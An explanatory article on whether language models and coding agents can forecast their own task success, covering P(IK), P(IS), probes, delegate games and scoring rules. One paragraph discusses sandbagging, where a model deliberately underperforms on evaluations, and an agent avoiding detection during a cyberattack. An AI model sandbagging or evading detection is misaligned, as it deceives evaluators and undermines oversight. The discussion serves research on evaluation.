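# Whether language models can predict their own success before attempting a task

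## What it means for a model to predict its own success

Before giving an AI system a task, a person can ask it how likely it is to succeed. The answer is the system's prediction about its own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer who has to fix an error in an authentication service, which checks who is logging in. Before she delegates the bug to an AI coding agent, she asks the agent how likely it is to fix it. The agent can read the code but cannot yet change or run it. It estimates a 72% chance, explaining that the issue is well defined, the error message points directly to the problem, and the fix follows patterns already in the code. She delegates the bug to the agent, and its patch fails.

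A forecast of 72% leaves a 28% chance of failure, so that failure alone does not make the forecast wrong. To test whether such forecasts are reliable, one would have to collect many bugs with forecasts near 72% and count how many the agent fixed. The count also means little unless it is clear which system would make the attempt, what tools it would have, how many tries it would get, and who or what would decide whether the bug was fixed.

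### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, chunks of text that are often several letters long. To produce a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software around it picks one, and the process repeats. The pick is usually partly random, so the same model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model gave it.

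A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Users often do not see this reasoning.

An agent is a language model that works in many steps with tools such as a browser or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model only produces text. A harness, the software that runs the agent, carries out the commands in that text and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next step. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. With fewer tools in its harness, the same model may have a quite different chance of fixing the authentication bug.

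A benchmark is a set of tasks and a grading method that stay the same for every system tested. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of issues reported on popular Python projects. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that worked before. A system's success rate is the share of tasks it solves under the benchmark's conditions.

### Four different questions

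Kaddour's engineer asks about the bug more than once. While the coding agent is working, she has another agent check its progress, which puts the chance of success at 78%. When the patch is complete, a reviewing agent puts it at 92%. The three numbers are estimates of different things, based on different information, so they shouldn't be read as one opinion growing firmer.

An in-advance forecast is a model's estimate, made before it attempts a task, of whether it will succeed. The model can base this estimate on the task description and perhaps on materials such as existing code, but not on any work towards a solution. Only an estimate made this early can help someone decide whether to begin.

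"Am I succeeding?" comes up once work is under way. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) gives it a precise form. At each step $t$ the agent should state a confidence $c_t$ such that

$$c_t \approx P(Y = 1 \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far (the prompt, the agent's actions, the feedback from its surroundings) and $Y$ is 1 if the agent ends up solving the task and 0 if it does not. The target is the eventual outcome rather than the correctness of the current step. On a long task several next moves may all be reasonable, so there is often no fact about which step was the right one, whereas there is a fact about how the attempt ended. An agent that has just made a mistake it will easily repair should therefore still report a high number. When the history contains nothing but the prompt, the formula describes an in-advance forecast.

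After-the-fact confidence is a model's answer to the question "Did I succeed?", an estimate of how likely its finished result is to be correct. The model can check the answer or patch it has produced for faults. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) notes that most research on language models' confidence has been of this kind. A claim that a model "knows when it is wrong" may therefore describe only how well it judges answers it has already produced.

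A model asked how hard a task is, or how long it will take, might answer with a difficulty rating, a number of minutes or a number of tokens, but none of these is a probability of success. Difficulty and length are only loosely related to success. For example, a model will almost certainly succeed at renaming a variable in four hundred files, even though the task is long, but it may have no chance of recalling an obscure date, which takes only a few tokens.

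A model can forecast its own success fairly well without knowing anything about itself. If it has learned which questions are hard for everybody, it can give those a low probability of success and be right most of the time. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, saw that this could explain their findings. To test this, they took two models of about equal ability that were trained on different collections of text, and looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A question's general difficulty is the same for both models, so it cannot explain why each model would be more confident on the questions it gets right.

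A reasoning model can also attempt a task before predicting whether it will succeed. When asked for its chance of solving a short programming problem, it may solve the whole problem in its hidden chain of thought and then report its confidence in that solution rather than a forecast. To avoid this, Barkan and colleagues allowed the reasoning models no reasoning tokens when asking about short tasks. They could leave reasoning on for tasks that need many tool calls, since a model can't complete those by reasoning alone.

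### Success depends on the conditions

Whether a forecast of success is accurate depends on how many attempts the agent gets and how many of them must succeed. Suppose that an agent fixes a certain bug in 75% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. A forecast of 75% is then accurate for a single attempt. With three attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.25^3$, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. Anthropic treats these as two separate measures, pass@k for at least one success in k attempts and pass^k for success in all k. A programmer who can throw away bad patches cares about pass@k, while a company whose agent serves customers needs something closer to pass^k.

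A model's chance of success also depends on what its prompt contains. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Without a source, the model has to recall an obscure fact. If the prompt includes the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, the model only has to find the answer in the text, so it should predict a much higher chance of success.

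It is hard to say whether a model "knows" even a simple fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the example of where the Empire State Building is located. The model's answer may change with the phrasing of the question or the method of picking tokens, so no single answer settles what the model knows. The paper therefore measures knowledge by whether the model rates every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased. That is a reasonable definition of knowledge, but a model that meets it can still fail at the task. It could rank "New York City" above all other answers and still write something else, because tokens can be sampled at random.

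Success also depends on the grader, which is whatever decides that an attempt passed, such as a test suite, a second model, or a person. In Anthropic's terms, the outcome of a flight-booking task is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database, not whether the agent says it booked the flight. Graders can also fail an agent that did nothing wrong. Anthropic describes tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests looked for the file in one particular place. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.5, on a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and failed the evaluation as written. If an agent had forecast a 90% chance of success on that task, the grade would have counted against the forecast even though the agent solved the customer's problem.

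A statement such as "I have a 72% chance of fixing this" is neither true nor false on its own. Someone first has to specify the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the grader, because these define the event that the 72% refers to.

Barkan and colleagues specify the conditions of an attempt in their prompts, with varying detail. For short Python problems, they ask for the chance of a correct solution in a single attempt. This is the least specific prompt because it doesn't explain what "correctly" means, so the model has to guess how strict the tests will be. In an experiment where the model can accept or decline paid contracts, they tell it that it gets one generation with no chain of thought, and that a submission is correct only if it passes all the test cases. For long software tasks, they tell the model that it has 70 tool calls, and after each call they ask for the chance of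 resolving the issue with the calls that remain.

For some tasks, nobody can fully state what counts as success. Kaddour and colleagues chose programming because tests either pass or fail, and they note that a calibrated forecast (one whose probabilities match the observed frequencies) becomes ill-defined in creative work. A forecast that an essay will be "good" has no definite meaning until someone names a judge and a standard. Anthropic's rule of thumb for a usable task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed.

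### P(IK) and P(IS)

The term P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", comes from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. It is a model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a given question correctly when its answers are sampled at temperature 1. They compared this estimate with the true P(IK), which is the share of sampled answers that are correct. They drew 30 answers per question, so if 20 were right, the true P(IK) was two thirds.

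P(IK) is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has given any answer. The same paper uses P(True) for the probability that a specific answer already given is correct, which makes P(True) a kind of after-the-fact confidence. The definition of P(IK) also fixes the sampling temperature and treats the fraction of sampled answers that are correct as the true value.

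P(IK) is the probability that a model will answer correctly, so "know" is a slightly loose word for what it measures. A model usually answers correctly because it knows the answer, but it can also do so by chance. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, another researcher, in which a model is asked to name a composite number (one divisible by a smaller whole number other than 1) between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the numbers in that range are composite, so a model that picks numbers at random would have a P(IK) of about 0.75 without knowing what a composite number is.

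Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea to agents in 2026 under the name P(IS), "the probability that I succeed":

$$P(\mathrm{IS}) := P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}).$$

Here $t$ is the task, $M$ is the underlying language model, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when someone asks for the estimate. P(IK) suits a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model either produces the fact or doesn't. For the authentication bug, P(IS) is the better fit because success depends on a sequence of file edits, commands and test runs, during which the agent will learn things it could not have known at the start.

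The term $\mathcal{I}$ lets one definition cover every stage of a task. If $\mathcal{I}$ contains only the issue and read-only access to the code, P(IS) is a forecast made before the attempt. If it also contains a partial record of the agent's work, P(IS) is an estimate of progress, and with the finished patch, it is confidence after the fact. A reported P(IS) is therefore hard to interpret unless $\mathcal{I}$ is reported too. P(IS) also depends on the harness, the budget and the grader, but these are only implicit in the words "agent succeeds", so two studies can both report P(IS) while measuring quite different events.

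In this set-up, one run of the model gives the estimate and a separate run attempts the task, possibly with different instructions and information. The first run is estimating how well the second would do, rather than consulting a plan that it will later carry out itself. Any self-knowledge it has must therefore come from what the two runs share.

### Why the forecasts matter

A long agent run uses computing time and money, and it delays the person waiting, who could have given the task to a colleague or a stronger model. Some failures also leave things worse than before. An agent that edits files or changes records as it goes can build later steps on an early mistake, and somebody then has to undo all of those steps.

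Barkan and colleagues use contracts that pay an agent one dollar for correct code and charge it one dollar for incorrect code. An agent that cares only about its average profit should accept a contract whenever its chance of success is above 50%. If it believes its chance is 80% when it is really 40%, it expects to gain 60 cents per contract but loses 20 cents on average. The wrong forecast causes the loss, since accepting would be the right decision if the chance really were 80%.

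People face the same problem when they delegate tasks to an agent. A team might let an agent start only the tasks it predicts it is likely to complete, or might accept finished patches automatically when the agent is highly confident in them and send the rest to a human reviewer. Both policies use the agent's estimate of its own success as a safety check. If those estimates are too high, as researchers have repeatedly found with coding agents, the check will miss failures it was meant to catch.

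More accurate forecasts would also have drawbacks. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack for a malicious user risks detection each time an action fails, so an agent that can tell in advance which actions will fail is more dangerous. They make a similar argument about sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a test. To reach a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it could answer correctly. If it overestimates itself, it will deliberately answer too many questions wrong, miss more of the others than it expected, and score far enough below its target that evaluators may well notice.

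## How to obtain a forecast before the attempt

Researchers get a language model's forecast before the attempt in three main ways. They ask the model for its percentage chance of success, estimate that chance from the model's internal activations after it has processed the question, or let the model skip questions and see which ones it skips.

### Asking for a percentage

BigCodeBench is a benchmark of 1,140 short Python tasks. To get a forecast for each one, Barkan and colleagues use a two-part prompt. In the first part, they tell the model not to solve the upcoming problem, only to predict whether it could. They add that the model may have to solve the problem later if it predicts success, and that failing then would be "a very costly mistake". In the second part, they give the problem and ask how likely the model is to solve it in a single attempt, from 0% to 100%. The model has to reply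 with only the number. The researchers separately prompt the same model to write the function, and use the benchmark's tests to decide whether it succeeded.

Barkan and colleagues included the warning about cost to make the model estimate carefully without explicitly telling it to avoid overconfidence. In their contract experiment, they do tell the model that accepting a contract and then failing is a sign of overconfidence. On long software tasks, they tell it that they are evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not whether it completes the task. Because these prompts steer the model differently, an 80% estimate from one may not mean the same as an 80% estimate from another.

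Asking the model how likely it is to succeed works with any model that can reply to text, including commercial models whose internals only the company can see. It needs no training data and gives a probability directly, so it is the obvious method for people who only want to use a model. The probability may be inaccurate, though, and in 2022 the results were discouraging enough that one team chose a different method.

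### The trained P(IK) head

Kadavath and colleagues first considered training a model to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a multiple of 10%. They hoped that a few worked examples in the prompt would then help its forecasts generalize to new kinds of task. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they dropped the approach, though they thought it worth revisiting.

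Instead, they added a value head to the model, a small extra output that turns the model's internal state into a single number between 0 and 1. For training data they used the 30 answers they had sampled for each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the training set got 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". For that question, training minimises the loss

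$$L(p) = -20 \ln p - 10 \ln (1 - p),$$

where $p$ is the head's output. The loss is lowest where $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 2/3$, the share of correct answers. The best the head can do is therefore to output the success rate itself, rather than a yes or a no. The researchers read the head at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. They also adjusted the whole model during training, not only the head, so the forecasts come from a model that has learned to forecast and may not reflect what the original model "knew".

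The largest model's forecasts were very well calibrated on trivia questions that were not used in its training. They also separated the questions it could answer from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a random solved question got a higher forecast than a random failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUROC on other tasks for a head trained on trivia alone and for one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. Neither head was trained on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

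| Test tasks | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The head trained on trivia did better than chance on every task, but its forecasts on new tasks were often far off, mostly too low. On story completion, it gave low forecasts to nearly everything. Training on all four kinds of task fixed this. That training also improved calibration on the word problems, but the forecasts there went from mostly too low to too high. Forecasts from a head like this are reliable only on tasks similar to those it was trained on.

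Kadavath and colleagues compared models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The AUROC of the trivia-trained head generally rose with model size on arithmetic, story completion and Python functions. The smallest models were also the worst calibrated on trivia. The researchers tested word problems only on the largest model, because the problems were too hard for the smaller ones to give informative results. These findings are for a trained head in one family of models, so we can't infer from them whether larger models give better percentages when simply asked.

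The head also responded to context added to the prompt, although it had trained only on questions without any. For the question about the rodeo hall of fame, the 52-billion-parameter model forecast 18% without a source and 78% with the Wikipedia article in the prompt. On word problems, showing more of a correct hint generally raised the forecast. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower forecasts than good hints but still partly misled the model, and hints taken from a different problem lowered the forecast. The forecasts wouldn't have changed in these ways if the head had only memorised which trivia questions the model could answer.

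It is less clear how much of this is self-knowledge. In the test with two comparable models, here called A and B, A alone answered 650 questions correctly (A's set), and B alone answered 826 (B's set). A's average forecast was 46.3% on its own set and 40.8% on B's. B's was 47.7% on its own set and 40.9% on A's. Each model's average forecast was therefore only about six percentage points higher on its own set.

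Kadavath and colleagues also trained two models, A and B, to forecast each other's results. B forecast its own success better than A did (0.872 against 0.846), but both forecast A's success equally well (0.863 each). The head seems to have learned mostly how hard a question is in general.

### Reading the forecast from internal activations

A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score without changing the model. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce for each token as it processes text. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the question, which can reflect the whole question before the model has produced any of the answer.

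Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built their probe as follows:

1. They gave the model a question, preceded by three example questions with answers to fix the format, and recorded the activations $h$ of one layer at the question's last token.
2. They let the model answer at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and graded the answer as right or wrong.
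3. After doing this for thousands of questions, they averaged the activations over all the questions the model got right, giving $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and over all those it got wrong, giving $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ is a direction pointing from failure towards success.
4. For a new question, they measured how far its activations lie along that direction, starting from the midpoint $\mu$ of the two averages:

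$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

A positive score means the activations lie on the side of the questions the model answered correctly. The score is not a probability, and converting it to one would require fitting it to a record of successes and failures. The researchers could skip this step because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

The layer for the probe was chosen by testing every second or fourth layer on 10,000 trivia questions set aside for the purpose. Probes on early layers performed poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the network. A probe trained on about 160 questions was usable, and one trained on 2,560 performed as well as one trained on the full set of more than 48,000.

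The experiment covered six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on trivia and tested it on trivia and five other sets of questions. They compared the probes with verbal forecasts and assessors. For a verbal forecast, they asked the model to state, as a percentage, how confident it was that it could answer the question. An assessor is a classifier trained on past results to predict which questions the model gets right. Its input is a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, and it has no access to the internals of the model being tested. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models.

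| Test questions | Probe | Verbal forecast | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (training set of probe and assessor) | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

On trivia, the assessor was slightly better than the probe, so predicting success on familiar kinds of question doesn't require access to the model. On new kinds of question, the assessor got much worse, while the probe mostly kept its performance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the model's activations contain information about its ability that the question's text doesn't.

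The comparison is somewhat unfair to the verbal forecasts, which look weak here. The probe was trained on thousands of graded examples, while the models gave their percentages without seeing any. Five of the six models were also fairly small, and some of those gave percentages no better than guessing on most of the question sets. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, did better, and on arithmetic its stated percentages beat the probe, 0.91 to 0.84.

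The probe trained on trivia failed most clearly on the word problems, where its predictions were close to chance for every model. Training it on more trivia questions didn't help. A probe trained on the word problems themselves did noticeably better, so there is some signal, but it lies along a different direction from the one for facts. The example answers in the prompt were numbers with no working, and the models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

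In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes predicted how hard people find a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). The paper also suggests that reasoning makes success harder for a probe to predict. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its success rate fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one, even though the model solved more problems. This is probably because a longer chain of thought leaves more of the outcome undecided when the probe is applied.

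A probe can also pick up something trivial, such as prompt length. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that length alone predicts better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass. The probe still predicted success when the researchers controlled for length. The same check is worth running on any new probe.

Once trained, a probe needs only one pass over the question and a multiplication, whereas methods that compare a model's sampled answers typically need 10 to 20 answers per question. But a probe requires access to the model's internals. Anyone can get that access for open models by downloading their weights, but for most commercial models only the company that runs them could use a probe.

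### Inferring a forecast from choices to answer or pass

A language model is trained on much human writing about being sure and unsure, so it can produce a plausible statement of confidence whether or not anything inside it corresponds to that statement. Some researchers therefore set up a game in which the model does better if it can predict which questions it will get right, instead of asking it for a number.

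*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report on the forum LessWrong, uses a test called the Delegate Game. The researchers first ask the model every question in an ordinary test to learn which ones it can answer. In the game, the model gets each question again and either answers it or hands it to a teammate, trying to maximize the number they get right together. Before the game starts, the prompt shows the teammate's results on earlier questions so that the model can judge the teammate's ability. If the model can predict its own success, it should hand over mostly the questions it failed in the first test.

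On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, eight of 11 models scored higher on the questions they kept than on the whole test. Only two did so on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. To find out whether the subject or the format made the difference, the researchers rewrote the factual questions as multiple choice and the science questions as short answer. Several models that had failed on the factual questions now succeeded, and the short-answer format substantially hurt performance on the science questions. So the format mattered more than whether the question called for facts or reasoning.

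This accuracy measure also depends on whether a model hands over too many questions and whether its answers change between the test and the game. The report therefore also measures the correlation between the decision to answer and success in the first test. The correlation would be 1 if a model kept exactly the questions it had got right, and 0 if its choices were unrelated to its ability. Most models scored above zero, but the best reached only 0.32.

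Some of that could come from surface cues such as question length. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used the same game and controlled for such cues, including topic, question length and human ratings of difficulty. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still showed a significant link between success and the choice to answer, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four question sets.

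However, success on a single test is a noisy measure of confidence. When Ackerman instead used how evenly a model spread its probability over the answer options, the best correlation was close to 0.5. Models do seem to act on a weak internal signal of confidence.

The choice also depends on how readily a model delegates questions. Some models rarely delegated, even when the teammate had answered every earlier question correctly, while others delegated far too often. The interim report found the same general pattern in a version with no teammate, where the model could only answer or pass. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a higher team score than the better of always answering and always delegating, and it did so on only two of the four question sets.

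A choice also carries less information than a percentage. If a correct answer earns $a$ points, a wrong one costs $b$ and a pass is worth nothing, a model that maximises its expected score should answer whenever

$$p > \frac{b}{a + b}.$$

Each choice shows only whether the model's estimate is above or below that threshold. To get something like a percentage, a researcher would have to repeat the question with different stakes.

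A model may sense that it can answer a question without being able to tell what its answer will be. The interim report tests this with a second game. The researchers tell the model that its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and ask it to choose a different one. A model that could anticipate its own answer would know which option to avoid. Changing the prompt can itself change the answer, so the researchers compared the results with those from a neutral version, in which they told the model only that its earlier response was lost. Several models changed their answers more often than in the neutral version, but even for the best models the increase was only about a quarter of what it should have been. A model's sense that it will succeed doesn't seem to depend on working out the answer first.

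### Keeping the attempt out of the forecast

A reasoning model told not to solve the problem can still solve it in its hidden chain of thought before stating a percentage. The forecast may then take at least as much computation as an attempt, which defeats the purpose of asking first.

Barkan and colleagues list their remedy, a reasoning budget of zero, as a significant limitation of their work. The model makes both its forecasts and its attempts without its usual reasoning. That is a fair test of the model in that condition, but most people who use a reasoning model leave the reasoning on, which may change both its success rate and its forecasts. Even a budget of zero doesn't fully separate the forecast from the attempt on the easiest questions, because the model may have the answer to a question like "What is 5 plus 2?" as soon as it reads it.

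Agents could test a solution before forecasting. Kaddour and colleagues prevent this by giving the forecasting agent read-only access, so it can search the code and its change history but can't edit files or run tests. They worry that an agent with a partial solution would base its estimate on how good that solution looks instead of how hard the task is.

In one of their examples, an agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before any attempt, it put the chance of success at 45%, because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, and the agent couldn't look that name up. An agent that reviewed the finished patch found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

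An agent with read-only access can still draft a patch in its reasoning, but it can't find out whether the patch works, which is usually more informative than drafting it. The restriction also makes the forecast somewhat less realistic, since an engineer asked for an estimate might well run the failing test first. A study that let the agent run that test could still produce useful forecasts, but it would have to count the test run as part of the information behind them.

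### Wording and scale

The wording of a prompt can move all of a model's estimates up or down together. When Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished patches, telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 11 percentage points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed. The agent got no better at telling good patches from bad ones. For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the drop was larger on patches that failed, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasts made before an attempt may well shift with the prompt too, so a threshold such as "start only above 70%" makes sense only for the prompt it was tested with.

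Small changes in wording may do little harm. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in answers to 100 queries, using two phrasings with the same meaning, and the scores from the two phrasings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. This suggests that rewording largely preserves the order of the scores, but it doesn't rule out a shift in their level, since a phrasing that added ten points to every score would still give a correlation of 1.

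The scale on which a model reports its confidence also affects the forecast. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 use only a few round numbers. If a model gives 90% for most tasks, its forecasts are of little use for ranking them. The paper found that a scale from 0 to 20 gave better confidence estimates.

### Whether the number guides what the model does

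Barkan and colleagues note that the percentage a model states may not be the "true confidence" behind its decisions. In their contract experiment, the decisions largely matched the stated percentages. But the model wrote its percentage before its decision in the same reply, so the percentage was already in the text when the model decided.

Stated confidence matched the decision to answer or pass much less closely when the two came from separate prompts. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice to answer or pass. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero, so a model should answer whenever it puts its chance of being correct above two thirds. Yet the model passed on 26.8% of the questions for which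 it had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

Across all questions, the model's stated confidence had almost no correlation with its choice (−0.07) and little with the label (0.13). This is partly because 87% of the confidence numbers were 90 or higher, so they varied little. The model was also rating its confidence that "the answer is correct", which is not quite a forecast of an attempt. Still, anyone who plans to let a model decline tasks should test its choices directly rather than assume they will follow from its stated confidence.

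Activations may be closer to what drives behaviour. Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt urged them to answer. The probe consistently scored those questions lower than questions the model answered incorrectly. That is only a correlation, but the same paper describes an experiment in which Ferrando and colleagues intervened on a model directly. They found directions in the activations that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't. They could make the model refuse a question or invent an answer by pushing its activations along these directions.

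## How to score a forecast

Suppose a model forecasts its chance of success on ten tasks and then attempts each once. It solves three, with forecasts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and fails seven, with forecasts of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The forecasts are far too high, since the model solved only 30% of the tasks, but they still have some value because the solved tasks tended to get higher forecasts than the failed ones. So the level of the forecasts and their order need separate measures.

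In the formulas below, $f_i$ is the forecast for task $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the model solves the task and 0 if it fails, and $n$ is the number of tasks.

### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the success rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i .$$

In the example, overconfidence is 0.75 − 0.30 = +0.45. A negative value means the model underestimates its success rate. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, a model that forecasts 90% on tasks it always fails and 10% on equally many tasks it always solves has an overconfidence of zero.

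Calibration is a stricter requirement. Of the tasks a calibrated model forecasts at 70%, it solves 70%, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, sort the tasks into groups with similar forecasts, take the gap between mean forecast and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar f_k - \bar y_k\bigr| ,$$

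where group $k$ has $n_k$ tasks, mean forecast $\bar f_k$ and success rate $\bar y_k$. The example has four groups.

| Forecast | Tasks | Solved | Success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The weighted average of the gaps, or ECE, is 0.45. It equals the overconfidence because the forecasts are too high in every group. If they were too low in some groups, the ECE would be larger than the overconfidence.

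The ECE depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts, often into ten equal-width bands from 0 to 1, and it's unreliable when groups are small. With three tasks in a group, the success rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap at a forecast of 0.8.

### Discrimination and AUROC

Discrimination is the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks the model will solve than to tasks it will fail. AUROC measures it by comparing every solved task with every failed one. If $S$ is the set of solved tasks and $F$ the set of failed tasks,

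$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|F|}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in F}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[f_i > f_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[f_i = f_j]\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The example has 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The solved task at 0.9 ranks above six failed tasks and ties with one, which gives 6.5 points. The solved task at 0.8 ranks above four and ties with two, for 5 points, and the one at 0.7 ranks above two and ties with two, for 3 points. The total is 14.5 out of 21, so the AUROC is 0.69.

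### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The solved tasks contribute 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14 and the failed ones 3.79, which makes 3.93 over ten tasks, or 0.393.

Both the level and the order of the forecasts affect the Brier score. It also rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the model forecasts $f$, the expected score is

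$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2 ,$$

which is lowest when $f = p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The $p(1-p)$ part is there however good the forecast is, because the outcome itself is uncertain.

A Brier score means little without a reference point, such as the score of a forecaster who gives the overall success rate for every task. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of its tasks, so a constant forecast of 0.35 would have scored 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The forecasts the model made before attempting the tasks scored worse, at 0.33.

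### Level and ranking are separate abilities

The table compares the ten original forecasts with the same forecasts, each lowered by 0.45, and with a constant forecast of 0.30.

| Forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.393 |
| Original minus 0.45 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

The subtraction removes the overconfidence and lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.45². It doesn't change the order of the tasks, so the AUROC stays the same. The constant forecast has a perfect ECE and a much better Brier score than the original forecasts, but it is useless for choosing between tasks, while the original forecasts contain information about which tasks the model will solve.

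Anyone with a record of past forecasts and results can correct the level this way, though the record has to come from other tasks, not the same ten used in this example. Correcting the ranking takes new information about the tasks. Which matters more depends on the decision. The ranking is enough for someone who can make three attempts and wants to pick the most promising tasks, but someone who should start a task only if its chance of success is above 50% also needs the level to be right.

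The difference can be very large in real data. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) examined the confidence an agent stated at each step of 201 customer-service tasks, mostly close to 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. They corrected the level with a fitted curve and compared the scores before and after. AUROC changed by only 0.010. The logarithmic score, a strictly proper score that penalizes confident errors very heavily, improved by 5.67 nats (units of natural logarithm) because the stated confidence had been badly wrong in level. Even so, the corrected forecasts were only 0.008 nats better than forecasting the average success rate every time, so the agent's confidence contained very little information about success.

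### Why a single AUROC misleads for agents

Researchers usually calculate a single AUROC over all the forecasts in a data set, called the pooled AUROC. When forecasts are made in advance and each task is attempted once, pooled AUROC compares tasks with each other, which is what someone choosing between tasks needs. But if the data set mixes easy and hard sets of questions, a model that only recognises which set a question comes from can get a misleadingly high score. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns that, of two methods, the one with the better pooled score can even be worse within the individual sets.

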